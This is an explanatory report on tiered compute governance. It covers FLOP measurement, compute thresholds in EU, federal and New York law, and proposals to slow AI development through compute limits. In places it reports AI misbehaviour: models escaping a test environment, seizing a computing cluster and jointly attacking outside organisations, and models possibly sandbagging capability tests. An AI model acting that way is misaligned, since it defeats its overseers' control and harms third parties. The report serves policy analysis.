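# Tiered compute governance: from monitoring AI computing power to limiting it, and how a government could move between the tiers

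## What compute governance is and what a tier contains

Compute governance means controlling artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. Compute refers both to the processing power that companies use to build and run AI systems and to the chips that supply it. Governments already act on compute by subsidising chip factories, funding supercomputers for researchers, restricting exports of advanced chips to rival states, and asking companies to report unusually large AI projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as the most prominent regulatory lever in both existing laws and proposed international agreements.

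A tiered regime arranges such controls in levels of increasing strictness. At the lowest level, a government only monitors compute. At higher levels, it limits how much compute companies may use for more capable systems, and at the top it forbids the largest projects. Disputes about these regimes are often about quantities (how much compute, whose, and used for what), so the units need explaining first.

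### Chips, FLOP and FLOP/s

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting billions of numbers called parameters. Learning takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips carry out in parallel. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a computing job is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Regulators need both measures because rules about models refer to total FLOP and rules about data centres usually refer to FLOP/s.

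The usual unit for measuring AI computing power is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. At its launch, NVIDIA (2022) gave a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 10^15 FLOP/s. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add up the computing power of different chips. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit remains in use, although by then the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

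The conversion from chips to FLOP is a multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act, set it out as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Together they deliver 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate a job of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a job of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days. Both totals recur as legal thresholds.

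A run of 290 days is close to the practical limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of compute, expects on economic grounds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A company that wanted 10^26 FLOP would rather use 100,000 chips and finish in 29 days. The largest developers have far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, the whole fleet would pass 10^26 FLOP in roughly 40 hours. No company gives its whole fleet to one job, but with fleets this large, a total that once took a large cluster most of a year can become routine.

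Each term in the formula is open to some dispute. Utilisation varies, and in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume only 15% to 35% for the main training phase of the Chinese models they study. At 20%, the 29 days in the example become 58. The number format also matters, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a company that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can reach a threshold in half the time. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error and also allows a method that needs no chip records. For many language models, the total is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion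 tokens, the total is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Training, inference and R&D compute

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Answering a user once takes a minute fraction of the compute used in training, but popular models produce an enormous number of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, using data from the years around 2020, that inference used most AI compute. The balance can be different at a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025.

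R&D compute is a wider category than training. Before the final training run of a model it will release, a company tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the necessary figures. Three companies are a small sample, and the percentages measure spending rather than FLOP. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, a rule that applies only to the final run does not cover most of the development effort.

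The amount of compute attributed to a training run depends on which work is counted as part of it. The European Commission includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even samples the company discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and exploratory research that contributes only through lessons learnt by humans. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for hard caps on compute, Aguirre (2025) instead adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. The same small model could therefore be well below a threshold by the Commission's count and far above it by Aguirre's.

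### Why compute can be governed at all

Most proposals now rest on an argument from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, non-profit institutes and OpenAI, who credit T. Hwang with an early version in 2018. They argue first that compute matters, because the compute used in notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months, and larger runs have reliably produced more capable models. Their second claim is that a government can regulate compute in a way that it cannot regulate the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They base this second claim on four properties of compute.

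*Compute is detectable.* A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Only around 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. But an owner could hide a facility underground or inside another plant, and observers can't tell what a data centre's chips are computing just by seeing the building.

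*Compute is excludable.* Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same processing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a public algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

*Compute is quantifiable.* Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure, and citation counts and similar metrics are poor guides to it.

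*Very few suppliers make the chips.* The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, although Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also supply AI chips. Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

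Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are their own judgements. Their affiliations also invite some suspicion, which four of them, including Heim and Anderljung, call healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, since OpenAI has an interest in how governments regulate its industry. But the physical facts about chips and factories do not depend on who reports them, and the UN board, which cites the 2024 paper, makes the same case.

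Most product regulation deals with harmful products and their use, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for a government to intervene before an AI model exists. First, training a model takes a large, conspicuous quantity of hardware, while running the finished model takes relatively few chips, so a regulator can no longer find every copy once the model's parameters have leaked or been stolen. Second, some harms do not depend on how widely a model is used. For example, a single user could obtain the design of a pathogen and pass it on.

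The argument applies to large general-purpose models and much less to small ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10^23 operations. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues add that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

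### The quantities a rule can act on

A lawmaker who wants to use compute must pick something to measure, and four candidates dominate the proposals.

The total FLOP of one training run is the most familiar measure of compute. It can be tied to an identifiable model, and a company can estimate it in advance, but it leaves out the experiments that account for most R&D compute.

A threshold on cluster size, measured in FLOP/s, applies to a building and its owner. Aguirre would require special verification for any high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s at peak speed. Such a rule takes effect before any training run starts. It also covers clusters used only to serve customers, and it would be less effective if developers learnt to train efficiently across many small sites.

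A company's yearly R&D compute covers experiments and final runs together. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on this total, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate ceiling on single runs as insurance against evasion. The difficulty is separating R&D compute from inference compute. For example, a company could have an outside customer generate training data and buy it back.

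Finally, a rule can apply to the sale and location of chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that governments could track shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology, but that there are no working prototypes of chips that securely report their own location. Knowing where chips are does not show how they are used, but most other rules depend on knowing their location. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, so a duty on chip owners would fall mainly on those providers rather than on the two AI developers.

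### The six parts of a tier

A tier is one level of a graduated regime. A complete description of a tier has six parts, and Aguirre's plan is one of the few that include something for each.

| Part | Meaning | In Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the rule measures | Total training FLOP; speed of inference in FLOP/s |
| Level | The number at which the rule applies | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP/s for inference |
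| Duty | What companies must do or refrain from doing | Stay below both numbers; register every run above 10^25 FLOP |
| Check | How the regulator knows | Large clusters report their activity and need regular permission from a remote controller |
| Trigger upward | What makes the regime stricter | Better algorithms, for which an international agency can compensate by lowering the caps |
| Trigger downward | What makes it looser | Strong evidence of safety, for example provable guarantees |

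The level can be a threshold, above which a duty begins, or a cap, which nobody may exceed, and the plan contains both. "Upward" here means towards stricter control, even when the number in the rule goes down.

Proposals tend to be more specific about the first four parts than about the triggers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on slowing American AI development, ends by classifying such schemes by target, incentive, authority, auditor and the auditor's access. The classification has no separate category for the conditions for tightening or relaxing a scheme, although the post does recommend adjusting the limits as measured capabilities change. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, builds its version of "pacing" around a trigger. Its plan would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and if a company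 crossed the threshold, incentives would push compute and talent towards other work.

Some authors use "tier" for classes of AI system. Aguirre, for example, sorts systems into five risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, with no duties at the bottom and prohibition at the top. Such a scheme can operate permanently without any change in the law. Moving a whole regime to another tier is a bigger step, because it changes every large developer's duties at once.

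### Three tiers and four positions

The proposals fall into three broad tiers. Under monitoring, companies report large runs or clusters, test their models and answer questions, but may use as much compute as they can buy. Partial limits let companies train new models but restrict how much compute they can use to do so. As one possible setting, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to openly published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Strict limits prohibit training runs above a fixed size. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would ban such runs, restrict research that undermines the ban, and verify one another's compliance, while people could keep using existing models.

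Four positions follow from these options:

- **Monitor only:** governments should collect information about large-scale AI development and leave its size and speed alone.
- **Slow development:** governments should restrict the compute that goes into AI research, so that safety work and public institutions have time to keep up.
- **Impose strict limits:** governments should stop the training of more capable general-purpose models until there is good evidence that it is safe.
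- **Reject mandatory limits:** governments should not ration compute at all, because the power to do so would stifle competition, entrench large companies and threaten civil liberties.

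## Monitoring without limits: thresholds that trigger scrutiny

The best-known defenders of the monitor-only position accept that large models could cause serious harm, and they want governments to examine those models closely. But they doubt that a government can use an amount of compute to decide what to forbid. Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the reasoning in most detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI reach a similar view in a law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Both groups treat a compute threshold as a filter that picks out the few models that deserve scrutiny. What the developer must do next depends on what the scrutiny finds.

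### The filter argument

Training compute is only loosely connected to danger, and Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy". The connection depends on three imperfect correlations. First, training a model with more compute reduces its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, following regular mathematical relationships called "scaling laws". Second, models with lower loss are usually more capable, although some abilities appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale. Third, more capable models are usually more dangerous, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse them and how well society can defend itself.

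One approach matches the strength of a duty to the quality of the evidence behind it. Regulators can rarely find a measure that is both easy to take and closely related to risk. Crude measures should therefore trigger cheap, provisional duties, while expensive or final requirements need a more precise measure. Under this approach, a compute threshold can justify requiring a company to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, but it cannot determine which safeguards the company must install. If the tests reveal dangerous capabilities, the regulator can require safeguards suited to them. Otherwise, the company should be free to drop any precautions it took in the meantime.

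The same reasoning counts against using compute as a ceiling, because mistakes there are much more serious. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on testing, but a cap would keep everyone from having that model.

Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons why a regulator cannot begin by testing every model for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators have no standard tests, and small changes in prompting can alter a score. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter to the regulator. Above all, nobody can test the finished model until the company has paid to build it. By contrast, a company can estimate its training compute in advance, and a cloud provider can help confirm the figure without seeing the company's data or code.

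A filter like this also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, far more than most universities and start-ups can afford. They point to similar filters in other fields, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. That threshold doesn't cap how many users a platform may have, and some of the platforms above it may be harmless.

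The choice of threshold depends on whether a government would rather miss some risky models or scrutinize some harmless ones. In 2024, the leading models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 therefore covered only models larger than any then known, whose abilities were the hardest to predict, while a threshold of 10^25 also covered the leading models. A much lower threshold soon covers too many models to manage easily. Pistillo and colleagues count over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017.

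The threshold also has to change over time, sometimes down and sometimes up. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. There are two reasons to raise it: cheaper computing brings smaller companies over it, and experience may show that models of a given size are harmless. Heim and Koessler offer no formula for weighing these considerations, and it is hard to see what one would look like.

Their advice to count only pre-training, the main run on a broad body of data, is now dated. They gave it partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total compute. IFP now describes the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind leading American models as compute-intensive, and New York's new law counts it.

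A more basic objection, from a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), is that any rule that identifies powerful models by their characteristics may quickly go out of date, even if a regulator has the power to update the criteria. The paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the models instead, much as American law already does in insurance and financial services. Recent state laws go some way towards this by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold, but a rich company that built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP would still fall outside them.

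These arguments don't rule out every limit. Pistillo and colleagues list, without rejecting, proposals for a second, higher threshold above which nobody may train. Heim and Koessler accept that compute alone can determine a company's duties if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few wealthy firms, as with identity checks by the largest cloud providers. But they object to using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

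### What each monitoring tool reveals

A government that only monitors still needs several sources of information. A chip registry shows who bought the hardware, and reports on large clusters show where someone has assembled it. Cloud records show how long a customer used it. The government depends mostly on the developer to learn the purpose of the work and its results.

Developer reports provide the most information. A company can disclose what it plans to train, how it protects the model's weights (the learned parameters) from theft, and what its safety tests found. Few people outside the company can know these things, which makes the reports valuable but also hard to verify.

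Cloud providers can supply a partial check because they already record chip types and chip-hours for billing. "Know-your-customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would also require them to verify each customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. A customer can evade this check by splitting a job among several providers, so that none of them sees the total.

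Chip-hours also do not show whether a customer is training a model or running one. Software can often infer this from power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result applies to cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

Cluster reports show the capacity to train before any training starts. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, required reports on clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size would not have to be reported, even though it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

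A chip registry would start monitoring one step earlier, when chips are sold. IFP recommends that American chipmakers track their customers and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, collect the information in a registry. Intelligence agencies could then compare it with what they know about data centres abroad. The registry works best if American companies design virtually all advanced AI chips, which is why IFP pairs it with tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It would not include chips that China makes for itself, and locating registered chips after the sale requires further technology.

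### The thresholds in law

Four sets of rules have put these ideas into legal form. In the table, "large" developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; duties have applied since August 2025 |
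| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations, with further duties for large developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
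| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations, with further duties for large developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's rule comes closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can rebut the presumption with evidence, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally risky. The Act goes beyond monitoring by requiring providers to mitigate risks and allowing the Commission to restrict a model. Heim and Koessler would base the choice of safeguards on test results.

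The American federal rule never became permanent. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to collect information from developers. That September the Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting rule, but it had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order. A separate proposal to make cloud companies check their foreign customers also became uncertain.

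California and New York then adopted the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's text, every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

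To prepare for enforcement, New York has opened a registration portal that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois will start a similar regime that requires independent audits on the same day as New York.

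The New York law uses compute to determine who must report, but it does not require the reports to include the amount of compute used. The responsible office could ask for the figure when a company registers. Without such figures, even the number of models above the threshold is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* relied on Epoch AI's estimates, which in May 2026 showed three models above 10^26 FLOP, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three is Anthropic's, yet New York expects Anthropic to register, which implies that it has also trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

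CSIS also found that modest bills resembling what companies already do have passed, while stricter ones have failed, including California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Some supporters of the modest laws see them as a first stage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

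*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive law of its own. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. But in November one of the bill's sponsors released a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

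All these rules depend heavily on what companies choose to tell the regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that the EU, US and UK approaches rest on self-reported compute figures. None of the three had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate, whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run, or whether it had split up the work to stay below a threshold. The finding fits the UK only loosely, because its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and uses no compute threshold.

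A developer that understates its compute by 30% gains only a few months before its next model crosses the threshold, because leading training runs grow so fast. A concealed run is far more serious. The safeguards against concealment are mostly legal, such as California's protection for employees who report wrongdoing. New York dropped this protection from its own law.

### Preparing for limits without imposing them

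In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. They feared that AI systems would soon carry out AI research themselves. In August IFP responded with a plan for what the government should do before deciding whether to slow AI development. IFP found good evidence that companies were moving quickly towards automated research, but was much less certain how far this would accelerate AI or what harm it would do.

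IFP has doubts about pacing, a term it considers vague enough to cover many different policies. It warns that slower progress could delay economic growth and new medical treatments, and that limits on American companies alone might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. It also warns that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing" without better technology for checking compliance with an international agreement. Because of these doubts, IFP built its own version around a trigger.

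For the present, IFP proposes 23 measures that meet five criteria:

- They target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- They do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They do not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

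An immediate cap on training compute would have trouble meeting the third criterion, because it would be costly if the risks turned out to be small. Disclosure laws, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and research on verification meet it more easily. The plan does limit other countries: it would tighten controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly so that a longer American lead gives the government more time.

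The central institution in the plan is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced AI. CAISI would place some of its staff inside AI companies and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, a sum based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff. That is only slightly more than Heim and Koessler's estimate for renting the chips for one 10^26 FLOP run. IFP expects a real emergency to require substantially more.

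CAISI would also write guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities. These would set out which levels of risk are unacceptable, what should happen when a system reaches them, and how to move researchers and compute into safety work, defence and commercial services. IFP does not ask the government or the companies to commit to the guidelines, and sees their main value in the planning.

### The problem of speed

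Critics of the monitor-only position reply that a government which can only watch will act too late. IFP itself warns that an acceleration could come "quickly and with limited warning", and in its most worrying scenarios large jumps in capability arrive every week or even every day. The reporting laws require less frequent updates. New York will receive risk summaries every three months, and its new office will publish its first annual report in 2028. Even if a summary were alarming, the Act would not give the office power to stop a training run.

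In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. That is partly because the RAISE Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

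Governments can sometimes act quickly by using existing powers instead of waiting for a new statute. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The order was crude, since it restricted users by citizenship and did not stop Anthropic from continuing to train models.

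A defender of monitoring could answer that Congress should write more precise powers now and leave them unused until needed. IFP's guidelines would do part of this, but they would not be binding. If a company crossed one of their thresholds, officials would have a plan but would still have to find the legal authority to carry it out.

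## Slowing development: limits on the compute used for AI research

Supporters of the middle position want the government to slow AI development, while IFP wants it to prepare for a slowdown that may never prove necessary. Companies would keep training new models and selling existing ones, but public rules would limit how fast the models improve. Supporters worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems. If this loop speeds up, capabilities may grow faster than people can test and control them.

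### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

Signatories of the July 2026 letter that prompted IFP's plan, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They did not ask for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered this a strength of the letter, because people could sign it without believing that the time to act had come. OpenAI believed that the world would have to pace AI "at some point", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

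By September Amodei thought that point had arrived, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the OpenAI models that attacked outside organisations in July had worked together as a devoted group, against targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

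His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

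Amodei stressed that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm they had. He also accepted that voluntary action would not be enough. In a passage reproduced by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary, he wrote that regulating all leading American companies would work best because it would bind those unwilling to cooperate.

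Amodei thinks researchers would have had no good use for the extra time from a pause in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that are useful to study. He believes one or two more years of work on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk, if those years come before models reach critical levels of capability.

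On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The responsible agency could extend the wait. Under the pacing element, the authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not meet a standard tied to its capabilities.

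Anthropic has started with less. It will wait 14 days as an experiment and has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller research projects continue. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

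None of these five elements limits compute directly. But as Larsen and Dean point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labour, or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. Compute is the easiest input for a regulator to count, and most of the more detailed plans for a slowdown start with it.

### A pause in which chips serve only customers

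In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four ways the US government could slow the country's AI companies. The group had worked on them for less than a week and called them tentative. The group would begin with a short pause, move to either fixed shares of compute or a ban on using new models for research, and end with a limit on the risk each company is allowed to create.

During the pause, a company could use its compute only for external inference, meaning answering requests from outside customers. Chips not needed for this would stand idle. The company could not train models, run experiments or use its own coding agents for research, but it would keep its revenue, and the public would keep access to the models it already uses. The rule needs almost no preparation because an auditor would only have to check whether any chip was doing something other than serving customers.

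The group admits that some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile generated data for later training and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. A pause would also leave no compute for safety research, and an exemption would force the auditors to decide which research counts as safety research. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off. It estimates that a slowdown in the US alone could gain at most about a year before Chinese developers caught up.

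A short pause may also come at the wrong time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, published in June 2026, Felipe Calero argues that preparation achieves most in a "critical window", when models are close enough to a dangerous ability for researchers to learn from them but do not yet have it. Suppose the window would open in two years and last for one. A six-month pause today would delay the window by six months but leave it a year long. It could even shorten the window, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, allowing companies to progress faster afterwards. A slowdown that lasted through the window would lengthen it, to two years if development ran at half speed.

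Calero concedes that nobody will know exactly when the window opens. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a brake the government can adjust, although a full pause could still be right if danger arrives without warning.

The AI Futures Project has since moved towards pausing first. In August, its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin at once. On 1 December, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The disagreement reflects different estimates of the work remaining. Lifland expects that making the risk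 very small will take many years, far more than the one or two that Amodei hopes to use.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's split gives 70% of compute to customers and 25% to published safety research. Fixed shares would let training resume on the remaining 5%.

The 25% share is hard to enforce because safety research is difficult to distinguish from capabilities research. Most projects contain some of both, and the company knows far more about them than any regulator. The group proposes that companies publish the work done with this compute. A company that used it to improve its models would pay the whole cost, while its competitors would share the benefit. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and would seldom need to rule on its purpose.

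Requiring publication can also hinder safety research. Researchers learn most by experimenting on a company's best models with its own code, and a company that must publish everything will keep that code out of the experiments. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let auditors see the full records. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities research, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement worked.

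The 70% share also has a loophole, since answers to customers can become training data. To close it, the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their own external services. Even a company that didn't exploit the loophole would have to change a lot if, like OpenAI in 2025, it used only about half its compute for inference. Larsen and Dean give the example of an unrestricted company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and only 19% to serve customers. Such a company would need several times as much paid work to reach 70%, and might have to cut prices to find it.

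In its model, the AI Futures Project assumed that the shares take effect when companies reach Automated Coder, its name for AI that fully automates software engineering. It also assumed that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective research share 10%. Under these assumptions, the rule provides extra time, but mostly while capabilities are relatively low. The group would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI systems could help with safety research. A constant share therefore has a milder form of the problem Calero finds with a short pause.

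The government could correct for this by tightening the shares as capabilities rise. It would need a reliable measure of capabilities, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and would have to apply it to unreleased models. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research records.

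In November Larsen and Dean, who work with the same group, published a simpler version with a single cap on compute for capabilities research. The cap covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also serves safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast self-improvement, by about a year. A company that starts at 64% would have to cut its research compute by more than three-quarters to meet this cap.

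A company that loses most of its compute falls only a few steps behind, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. For the same reason, limits would damage the American lead less than they first appear to. Larsen and Dean do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use that time to set up a more durable regime.

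### Older models for AI research

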